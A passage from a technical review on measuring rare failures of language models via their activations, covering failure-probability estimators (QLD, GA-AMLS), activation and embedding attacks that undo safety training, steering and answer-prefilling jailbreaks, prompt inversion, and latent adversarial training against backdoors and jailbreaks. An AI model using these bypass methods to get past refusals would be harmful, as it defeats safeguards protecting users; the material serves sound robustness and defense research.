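times as far as either one alone, measured by sin α. For p = 2.4 this is 1.06. The nearest points on the boundary therefore lie along the single concepts, and a model with thousands of concepts may have many such points at similar distances. A flat boundary that both directions met at the same distance would have its nearest point at the even mixture, only 0.71 times as far away.

The 6% difference in distance is too small for any one of these points to account for most of the probability beyond the boundary. If the boundary lies at a distance of 4.75 along each concept, in coordinates where the activations are standard normal, it lies at 5.03 along the even mixture. The density there is only about four times lower than at the single-concept points. Because there are far more mixtures than single concepts, the mixtures together could account for most of the probability beyond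 the boundary.

Unequal sensitivities would reduce the number of useful nearest points. If the boundary is 1.5 times as far away along one concept as along another, the farther point is still a local minimum of the distance when p = 2.4. But moving from it towards the other concept raises the distance by less than 0.1% before the distance starts to fall, so a numerical search would probably miss it. The result also depends on the coordinates. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate raw activations, and whitening them would change the distances. Real activations also have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

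The edge of the plateau in the toy network is much closer to a sphere than to the flat boundary of a half-space. In one version with 8,192 concepts, a single concept broke the plateau at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3 and a random direction at 5.93, about 1.4 times as far. If the edge were flat, the distance to it in a typical random direction would be on the order of 100 times the distance to its nearest point, and half of all random directions would never reach it.

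This roundness comes partly from what the experiment measures, which is how far the later activation moves in any direction. If the layers in between were exactly linear, a threshold on that distance would give an ellipse, with p = 2. A threshold on the score of one particular token would instead give a flat boundary, because the score would rise on one side and fall on the other. A half-space may therefore still describe a specific failure, such as a high probability for one harmful answer, even though it does not describe the edge of the plateau. The superellipse experiments did not test this kind of boundary.

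### Random noise and directed perturbations

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025; first released in December 2023) showed early on how much a directed change to activations can affect a model's output. Fort used gradients to find a vector that made the model produce a chosen continuation when added to the embeddings of the first few tokens. The length of continuation he could control grew in proportion to the number of embeddings he changed. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, changing a single embedding made the model produce a chosen continuation of about 120 tokens exactly in about half of attempts.

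Replacing tokens was much less effective than altering embeddings. In the smallest Pythia model, one altered embedding controlled about 24 output tokens, while it took about eight replaced tokens to control one, a ratio of about 200 to 1. Fort argues that this is mainly because an attacker controls more information by altering an embedding, since it has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, while choosing a token supplies only about 16 bits. Replacing tokens controlled more output per bit, though. His method set no limit on the size of the change, so the results show how much an attacker can do with activations but not how small a change can cause a failure.

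A comparison with random noise requires perturbations of equal size. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, made one with 100 harmful requests. They added a vector to the activation at one layer before every generated token, and another model judged whether the answer was harmful. The vector was either Gaussian noise or based on the gradient for a harmful answer. These are the success rates at the layer where each method worked best:

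| Model | Gaussian noise | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety-trained | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% |

Without perturbation, the safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers. Random noise alone therefore undid much of their safety training, and using the gradient roughly doubled the effect of noise on Llama.

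These perturbations are large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as small. Gu and colleagues normalize the added vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation, so the two vectors have the same length. Adding random noise of that length turns the activation by roughly 45 degrees. The results are therefore compatible with plateaus that protect a model against small changes. They also don't show how much smaller than random noise a directed perturbation could be and still succeed, a comparison Ford and colleagues made for images.

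The gradient results also need caution. The printed formula adds the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer, which should make that answer less likely. This is probably a sign error in the formula, because replacing the harmful answer with a refusal weakened the attack, when under the printed formula it should have strengthened it. The method also takes a single gradient step, and the gradient is a poor guide over such a long distance, so a proper search might find much more effective directions.

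Gu and colleagues also report that 89% of requests for the safety-trained Qwen model, and 96% for Llama, had at least one layer where adding noise broke the model's safety. For Qwen, that means a request counted if any of 28 attempts worked. In a later paper, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026), they found that the most vulnerable layer can move after robustness training. Some requests remained vulnerable at every layer, so protecting one layer is unlikely to be enough.

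A directed perturbation can affect safety even when it has another purpose. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steering vectors for a range of behaviours and found that they changed the share of harmful requests that models answered, usually by less than 15 percentage points for plain requests. When the request came with a template-based jailbreak, some vectors raised the share by more than 30 points.

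The direction of a perturbation also matters when it is applied to tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, with random replacements at the same positions. HotFlip changed the output more in all six models tested, whether it replaced 5% or 30% of the tokens. In GPT-2 it also moved the activations further from their usual pattern. Replacing the same number of tokens (the same Hamming distance) can therefore change the activations by different amounts.

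### Activations that no text produces

An activation vector that makes the model fail matters to someone typing a prompt only if some text produces it or a vector with the same effect. Nearly all activation vectors are unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces them.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is smooth enough that it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameters with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different activations. Randomly initialized parameters therefore almost surely separate the prompts, and ordinary gradient training preserves this.

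Among 100,000 real prompts, no two produced the same activations in about five billion comparisons per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. In Phi-4-mini, it was 0.014, 1.336 and 9.020. These distances are in raw units, so a larger value doesn't necessarily mean a wider separation relative to the length of the activations. The test covered few of the possible prompts, so closer pairs may exist.

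Because the activations are distinct, one can recover the text from them. SIPIT, the method of Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem with gradient-based methods and also treats efficient computation as the main difficulty.

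SIPIT still works if each activation has moved by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. That limit allows for the worst direction, so random noise can be much larger and still rarely cause an error. If two candidates are 0.129 apart in a model with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 0.065 straight towards the wrong one makes them equally close. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 has a typical length of 1.28, about twenty times that shift, but it brings the activation closer to the wrong candidate with probability Φ(−3.2), or about 0.06%. The half-space formula is exact here because the points equally far from two candidates form a hyperplane.

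*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extended the proof to activation steering, showing that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt. Even if someone chooses the steering vector so that one position matches another prompt, the next position almost surely does not. This result is weak by itself, because shifting an activation by a billionth of its length would also almost surely make it impossible for any prompt to produce, without visibly affecting the model. The proof also does not cover models that round their activations to a limited set of values.

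Their measurements are more informative. They steered three small chat models towards either answering harmful requests or adopting an "evil" persona, then searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose activation came closest at each position. Unsteered activations matched a token's exactly, but steered ones were far from every token's. The closest token was usually the one already in the prompt, even under strong steering, and the resulting prompt produced ordinary behaviour. The calculation for random noise suggests that this happens because a long shift can leave the original text closest if the shift is nearly at right angles to the differences between token activations.

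This search covers only prompts of the same length, built up one token at a time, so Mishra and colleagues also tried placing up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model refused much less often, as it did under steering. Yet its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Text can therefore produce a behaviour first found by steering, even if it cannot produce the steered activations.

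A failure can matter even if no text can produce the vector that exposed it, because text may cause a similar failure in another way. When Mishra and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B to begin its answer with "Here", the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 92.8%, close to the 99.0% they got from steering. They counted successes by searching for particular phrases, so some of the answers counted as harmful may have been harmless or useless.

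Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the open question of how close the nearest reachable activation usually is. Counting prompts partly answers it for short ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius to 90% leaves only about 10⁻¹⁸⁷ of its volume. Even if the activation of every twenty-token prompt had a ball of this smaller size around it, together they would cover at most about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the original ball. Nearly all vectors in the original ball are therefore more than 90% of its radius away from every such activation. This argument does not cover the small part of the space where real activations cluster, and it fails for prompts of a thousand tokens because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

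Text may also not need to produce a failing vector exactly. If it can produce another activation on the same plateau, the later layers should respond to the two in almost the same way. But failing vectors may not have plateaus around them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the components of a sparse autoencoder, moved them gradually towards random activations, and measured how soon the activation at layer 11 changed by a set amount. Unlike real activations, the artificial ones did not sit on plateaus, even when they combined components realistically. The model's behaviour at an unreachable vector may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour at the nearest reachable one.

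Which activations are reachable also depends on the system. Fort points out that some models insert embedded images between the text tokens, and that some retrieval systems add encoded documents directly as vectors. An attacker who controls the image or the document can produce activations that no typed prompt could.

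## The nearest failing activation and probability estimates built on it

At the last layer of a language model, most obstacles to finding a design point disappear. The activations are continuous, the remaining computation is linear, and there is exactly one nearest failing activation. Wu and Hilton, who call it the shortest accepting vector, compute it as a step in Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). Like the token samplers ITGIS and MHIS, QLD estimates the probability that a random input makes the model output a chosen target token.

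### One nearest point

One matrix multiplication turns the final activation v, which has 512 coordinates in the benchmark's models, into the token scores. The model outputs the target token if that token scores higher than each of the other 48,261. Each comparison is a linear inequality in v, so it holds in a half-space, the region on one side of a hyperplane. If "failure" means outputting the target token, the failure set is the intersection of these 48,261 half-spaces.

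QLD takes its measure of distance from data. It runs the model on 65,536 random inputs, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the final activations, and whitens them:

u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where AAᵀ = Σ.

The coordinates of the whitened activations are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Rescaling the coordinates of v also changes Σ, so the distances between whitened activations stay the same. Whitening therefore removes the dependence on scale that makes distances between embeddings hard to interpret.

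If the whitened activations were normally distributed, their density would fall with distance from the origin. The shortest vector in the failure set would then be the most probable activation that produces the target token. This would make it a design point, with length β. Wu and Hilton describe it similarly, as the maximum likelihood activation under a Gaussian prior, given that the model outputs the target.

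An intersection of half-spaces is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If two failing points were equally close to the origin, the point halfway between them would also fail and be closer, so only one point can be nearest.

This argument doesn't hold at earlier layers because the layers that follow are nonlinear. The failure set can then have dents or separate pieces, and several points may tie for nearest.

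Even the normalization step just before the final matrix, LayerNorm, can break it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s, and usually applies a learned rescaling and adds a learned shift. The division is harmless on its own, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. With the shift, however, the condition for the target to beat another token becomes

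w·a + c·s(a) > 0,

where a is the activation before LayerNorm, and w and c depend on the two tokens. When c is positive, the activations that satisfy this condition are those outside a cone, which is not a convex set.

QLD avoids the problem by using activations from after LayerNorm. But LayerNorm gives all activations the same length before the learned rescaling, so real activations lie on a curved surface. The design point will generally lie off this surface, where no text can produce it.

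### Finding the point and recombining the samples

The search for the shortest accepting vector uses repeated projection. At each step, it picks a random half-space that does not contain the current point and moves to the nearest point that is inside. For a half-space w·u ≥ c, the move is

u → u + (c − w·u) w/‖w‖².

Repeating this eventually reaches a point in all the half-spaces, up to a small tolerance. To make the vector short, the algorithm multiplies it by 0.99 whenever it reaches the failure set, then resumes projecting. After 200 steps, it returns the next failing point it reaches. The constraints here are already linear, whereas the engineers' search has to approximate g by a linear function at every step. The result is only approximately the shortest vector, although a quadratic programming solver could compute the shortest one exactly.

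QLD then splits every whitened activation into a part a along d, the direction of this vector, and a remainder b perpendicular to d. Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, and QLD makes the stronger assumption that they are independent. If they were, the a of one activation could be paired with the b of any other, so n activations would give n² combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that lie in the failure set.

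The 65,536 activations give about 4.3 billion combinations, but QLD does not have to check each one. Because the failure set is convex, the values of a that cause a failure with a given b form a single interval. The algorithm sorts the values of a once, then looks up how many fall into the interval for each b.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example of how much independence can reduce the number of samples needed. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, while sampling until the failure occurs would take about 10¹⁸.

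How much QLD reduces the number of samples needed depends on how much a and b each contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with an example in which a and b are independent standard normal numbers. If failure depends on the sum a + b, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) samples to find a failure of probability p, while plain sampling needs 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If failure depends on a + 2b, QLD needs about p^(−5/9) samples, or 28,000 for the same p. If failure depends on a alone, recombining makes no difference, because each value of a causes a failure with every b or with none.

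Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest accepting vector, the design point, after trying several others. They reason that b has 511 dimensions, so for most directions it would have far more influence than a. But the design point's direction can give too much influence to a. If the boundary is flat, this direction is at right angles to it, and a alone determines whether the model fails. QLD then gives the same estimate as plain sampling, although FORM's flat approximation is exact in this case.

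Convexity also limits the saving when the boundary is not flat. A convex set lies beyond the plane that touches it at its nearest point, so every failing combination has an a of at least β. For normal activations, QLD therefore needs at least about 1/Φ(−β) samples. The earlier model that failed only when eight tokens were all "b" had a convex failure set, with β = 3.62 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. QLD would need at least about 7,000 samples there, still far fewer than 100 million. With QLD's actual 65,536 samples, the largest normal a would typically be about 4.2, so the estimate would usually be zero for any target with a larger β.

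### How accurate QLD is

Wu and Hilton compare QLD with a simpler method called Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each random input, GLD records the margin Δ, the target's score minus the highest score of any token. It then estimates how often Δ reaches zero by assuming that Δ follows a normal distribution with the sample's mean and standard deviation. In practice, Wu and Hilton use a formula based on the normal density and fit its four constants to known probabilities.

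These are the average Itakura–Saito losses on the benchmark, where lower is better:

| Model | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 |

GLD is hardly better than the constant. QLD is clearly better, but it has a higher average loss than ITGIS and MHIS at every model size. It beats both in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish tokens. On the four-layer model, QLD does well for random English words (1.57, against 2.70 for the constant) but barely improves on the constant for random hexadecimal strings (2.43 against 2.48).

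When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples, its performance improved and then levelled off below that of the token samplers. An uneven split between a and b only makes the estimate noisy, and that noise should disappear with enough samples. The remaining error must therefore come from treating a and b as independent.

Uncorrelated quantities can be far from independent. For example, the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius 1 are uncorrelated, and each exceeds 0.8 about 20% of the time. They can never both exceed 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.8² is more than 1, but recombining coordinates from different points would give about a 4% probability that both do. LayerNorm imposes a similar constraint by fixing the vector's length, though the effect may be small in 512 dimensions.

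Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tends to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest tokens. They also found a bug in the published code, which treated some points just inside a half-space as outside it. Their corrected version performs better than the losses in the table suggest.

### The first-order estimate

QLD uses the direction of the design point but not its length. FORM would use the length, β, to estimate the probability as Φ(−β). Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu report β or Φ(−β) for any token. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two methods, even though the QLD code already computes the design point.

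For normal activations, Φ(−β) would be an upper bound on the probability, because the whole failure set lies beyond the plane at distance β. The true probability could be much lower, since the target token has to score higher than thousands of others at once, and the failure set may be only a narrow corner of the region beyond the plane. In the example with eight tokens, the bound was 14,000 times too high.

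The bound also limits the distance β to the design point. If activations were normally distributed, β could be at most 6.0 for the benchmark's rarest targets and 4.3 for its most common ones. Whitened activations typically have a length of √512, or about 22.6, so real failures would usually occur much further out than the design point.

Real activations can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which could make Φ(−β) too low. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. For a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, the probability is 0.03% when the variance is also 1, nearly 300,000 times as high. The shape of the failure set could instead make Φ(−β) too high, and only a comparison with the benchmark's known probabilities would show which effect is larger.

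Of the methods tested on these models, GLD is the most similar to FORM. If the margin Δ were a linear function of normal coordinates, its mean divided by its standard deviation would be −β, and treating Δ as normal would give exactly Φ(−β). But Δ depends on the highest of 48,262 scores, and the token with that score varies between inputs. GLD's poor results are therefore not a fair test of Φ(−β) computed from the actual design point.

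### Approaching the failure set in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), moves through activation space towards the failure set without looking for a nearest point. It uses activations from before LayerNorm, so the points it generates do not have to have a fixed length. It whitens these activations and scores each one by

s(u) = the target's score − the highest score of any other token,

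running LayerNorm and the final matrix to compute the scores. The model outputs the target when s(u) is at least zero.

The method also needs a probability distribution over activations, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. They give every whitened coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with 2,000 real activations, called particles, and compute their scores.
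2. Set a threshold that 40% of the particles reach, or zero if that is lower. Record the share that reaches it.
3. Discard the other particles and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every particle at random for 900 steps, never letting its score fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Each stage multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 stages and one of 10⁻⁹ about 23. The subset simulation in RARETRAP uses the same idea on prompts instead of activations.

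The random moves in step 4 turn the copies into distinct samples. Each move proposes

u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

where π is the prior, h is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. This is a Langevin move. The gradient is that of the prior, not of the score, so it pulls particles back towards typical activations, while the rising thresholds drive them towards failure. The algorithm rejects any proposal whose score is below the threshold, and accepts or rejects the rest by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In tuning, random steps without the gradient had a median loss 2.1 times as high, even with twice as many steps.

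GA-AMLS takes roughly 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token and three to seven times as long as the token samplers.

### Why the ranking depends on the loss

Parulekar and Liu score the estimates with a loss of their own, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. Multiplying the result by p^(α − 2) makes a tenfold error count about the same for rare and common targets. The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0.

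The choice of α reverses the ranking of the two methods:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, which helps it avoid very large errors when α = 2. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but some of its estimates are far too low, and a few of these can dominate the average error. For a target with a probability near 10⁻⁵, a single estimate a million times too low adds about 500 to an average over 2,048 targets. Parulekar and Liu suggest QLD for audits of catastrophic risk, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, and GA-AMLS where false alarms matter too. However, QLD overestimates because of a faulty assumption, so its estimates are not guaranteed to be high for another model.

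Neither method is accurate. At α = 1.5, a loss of 17.3 corresponds to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67.3 to a factor of about 1,270. The token samplers did worse, with average losses between 225 and 707 at α = 1.5, largely because many of their estimates were zero. The samplers' lead over QLD in Wu and Hilton's results therefore depended on the correction fitted to known answers.

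GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model because of one input distribution, random hexadecimal strings. GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 on it, and QLD had 66. Without it, their average losses would be about 19 and 52.

GA-AMLS is most useful for the rarest targets. On the four-layer model at α = 1.5, its loss was 18.6 for targets that appeared 5 to 19 times in the benchmark's 4.3 billion runs, compared with 95.3 for QLD. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD had the lower loss, at 9.9 compared with 30.7 for GA-AMLS. The true probabilities of the rarest targets are uncertain, but GA-AMLS also did better than QLD at all three model sizes for targets that appeared 50 to 199 times, whose probability estimates have a standard error of at most 14%.

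### Heavy tails and the wrong prior

Splitting estimates the probability of failure under the prior, which can differ from the probability under real inputs. The evidence suggests this difference causes the worst errors. Repeated runs on the same target gave similar estimates, so chance variation in sampling explains little of the error. The particles also moved well, and their scores became nearly uncorrelated within tens of steps out of 900.

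Changing the prior had a large effect. When Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, a Gaussian prior gave a median loss 5.12 times as high as the Student-t prior with otherwise matching settings. They then tested 12 rare targets with hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model. With a Gaussian prior, the estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 92% of targets. With a Student-t prior, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom, this happened for 50% of targets with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five, and none with three. The prior made little difference when the inputs were Python tokens or English words.

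Heavy tails may not be the whole explanation. As printed, the prior has a scale of 1, which gives a variance of 3 with three degrees of freedom, 5/3 with five, 1.25 with ten, and 1 for the Gaussian. The priors with heavier tails were therefore also wider, while whitened activations have a variance of 1. For a normal distribution, raising the variance from 1 to 5/3 would alone raise a flat-boundary probability of 10⁻⁹ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Comparing priors of equal variance would separate the effect of heavy tails from that of width.

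With a Student-t prior, the estimate can again depend on which matrix A satisfying AAᵀ = Σ is used for whitening. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the whitened coordinates they give differ by a rotation. Rotation leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, but it changes a product of Student-t distributions because the heavy tails lie along the axes.

For the same reason, the most probable failing activation need not be the nearest one. Suppose there are two coordinates with this prior, and failure occurs when u₁ + u₂ is at least 8.49. The nearest failing point is (4.24, 4.24), at a distance of 6. The two most probable failing points are (7.85, 0.64) and (0.64, 7.85), where the density is about three times as high as at the nearest point. There are two because the prior has independent heavy tails, even though the failure set is a half-space and therefore convex.

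A multivariate Student-t distribution avoids this. Its heavy-tailed coordinates tend to be extreme together, and its density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the nearest failing point is again the most probable failing point. In the test with hexadecimal inputs, this prior reduced the share of severe underestimates from 8% to zero, but that is a change of only one target out of 12.

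These results all come from the same benchmark, whose models have at most four layers. Larger language models have a few activation coordinates with values far bigger than the rest. Parulekar and Liu found a similar unevenness in the activation variances of their small models, and whitening largely removed it. But whitening corrects only variances and correlations, so the coordinates can still have heavy tails or depend on each other. It is unknown whether independent Student-t coordinates describe a large model's activations well enough.

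### Estimating without samples in random networks

Both methods start from a sample of activations and extrapolate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the distribution of activations from the weights, without running the network on any input. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function applied to each neuron. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are standard normal.

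The method tracks the cumulants of the activations. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the third measure skewness. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. Each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly normal and a few cumulants describe it well.

The simplest useful version tracks the mean μ and covariance Σ. Multiplying by the weight matrix W turns them into exactly Wμ and WΣWᵀ. For the nonlinear function, the method treats each neuron's input as normally distributed, computes the mean and variance of the neuron's output from one-dimensional integrals, and approximates the covariances. It repeats these steps until it reaches the network's output. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ for a network of width n. At any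 fixed depth, the best version eventually beats sampling as the width grows.

To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often the input to a neuron in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and tracked cumulants up to the third. With about as much compute as running 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, where that many samples would usually contain no failures. It outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

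One of the alternatives is close to a test of FORM. It uses samples to estimate the mean m and standard deviation σ of the neuron's input, then returns the probability that a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 3, which is Φ(−β) with β = (3 − m)/σ. The failure boundary is flat because it is a threshold on one number, so any error must come from how the distribution is modeled. This estimate was clearly worse than the cumulant method, mainly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants.

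A small amount of skewness is enough to cause such an error. For a nearly normal variable with mean zero, variance one and skewness κ, the first correction to the probability of exceeding x is

κ(x² − 1)φ(x)/6,

where φ is the standard normal density. At x = 4 and κ = 0.1, this is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, about as large as Φ(−4) itself, so it doubles the estimate.

The method has so far worked only for shallow, wide networks with random weights. Its error grows with depth, and in networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the version that tracks four orders of cumulants was less accurate than sampling. ARC has started a public contest to improve the method. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest's second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

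Trained networks are harder because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm extra information about which cumulants to track and updating that information at each training step, but ARC has not yet shown that this works.

A method like this could make failures rarer as well as measure them. The cumulant estimate is differentiable, so a developer could train a network to lower its estimated failure probability without finding a failing input. Wu and colleagues tried a simple form of this by training a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

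## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) repeatedly finds a small change to a model's activations that makes the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. The developer doesn't need a text that causes the misbehavior, but LAT doesn't estimate how likely the misbehavior is.

### One training step

Choose a layer and split the model there. Let f be the part up to that layer and g the rest, so that f(x) is the set of activations for a text x and g(f(x)) is the model's output. LAT looks for weights θ that solve

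min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The sum runs over the training examples. The desired output is y, and L is a loss that is high when the model's output is far from y. Each example has its own perturbation δ, and ε limits the length of δ.

In the standard version of LAT that He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use as a baseline, one training step works as follows:

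1. Run the model on a text up to the chosen layer and record the activations.
2. Add a random perturbation and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Move the perturbation a distance of ε/5 in the direction of the gradient. If its length now exceeds ε, shrink it back to ε.
4. Repeat the gradient calculation and the move until there have been eight moves.
5. Compute the loss under the final perturbation, add the ordinary loss on the unperturbed text, and update the weights to lower the total.

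The inner search uses projected gradient descent, the same attack that Ford and colleagues used to find the nearest errors of image classifiers. It accounts for about two thirds of the computation, because each step requires running the model forwards and backwards. It is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so a low loss after training can mean either that the model has become robust or that the search has started to fail.

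### Fixing the distance instead of the failure

The search for a design point minimizes distance from the origin among points that fail, while LAT's inner search maximizes the loss among points within a fixed distance ε. If both searches were perfect, one could replace the other, since the smallest ε at which the inner search finds a failure is the distance to the nearest failing activation. In LAT, however, the developer chooses ε in advance, and it is measured from each training example instead of from the centre of a distribution.

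The two searches can also lead in different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the harm score is the larger of u₁ and u₂²/2, and the model fails when the score reaches 1. The nearest failing point is (1, 0). With ε = 3, the inner search goes to (0, 3) or (0, −3), where the score is 4.5, because the score at (3, 0) is only 3. Training would therefore begin with the second coordinate, although the nearest failure lies along the first. If the score rises steadily in one direction and the boundary is flat, both searches lead in the same direction.

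Computing a failure probability from either search requires a probability density, and LAT assumes no distribution of activations. Even with a density, the distance to the nearest failure would not determine the probability, which also depends on the shape of the failure set, as it did for image classifiers.

### From embeddings to the residual stream

Researchers were already training language models on perturbed embeddings in 2019. A gradient search over embeddings takes much less compute than a search for harmful tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used this approach to make chat models refuse harmful requests. Later papers call it continuous adversarial training (CAT).

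Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation into the residual stream. They expected later layers to represent concepts more abstractly, so a search there might trigger failures that are hard to reach through the input. The perturbations are meant to stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of, not to model an attacker who can edit activations. The search maximizes the loss on good examples without targeting any particular bad behaviour.

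They tested models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to triggers planted in the training data. After planting several in each model, they trained it further on clean data with adversarial inputs or embeddings, with LAT, or with random latent perturbations of the same length as LAT's. On ImageNet, they summarized the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by the area under a curve. LAT improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small image patch.

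The advantage was much smaller for text. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the corresponding differences were 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for backdoors. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding perturbations did with one training dataset and worse with another. Under some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger. These results are good evidence for LAT in image models, but for language models they mainly show that LAT is sensitive to its settings.

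### Aiming at a particular failure

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The perturbation minimizes

−log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal)),

where the model computes both probabilities with the perturbation in place. The weights then minimize the same expression with the two answers swapped. A separate loss on ordinary conversations, without perturbations, keeps the model useful. The search perturbs only the positions of the prompt, because the attacker and the model are working towards different answers.

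In the jailbreak tests, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and embedding perturbations. The success rates of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
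| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

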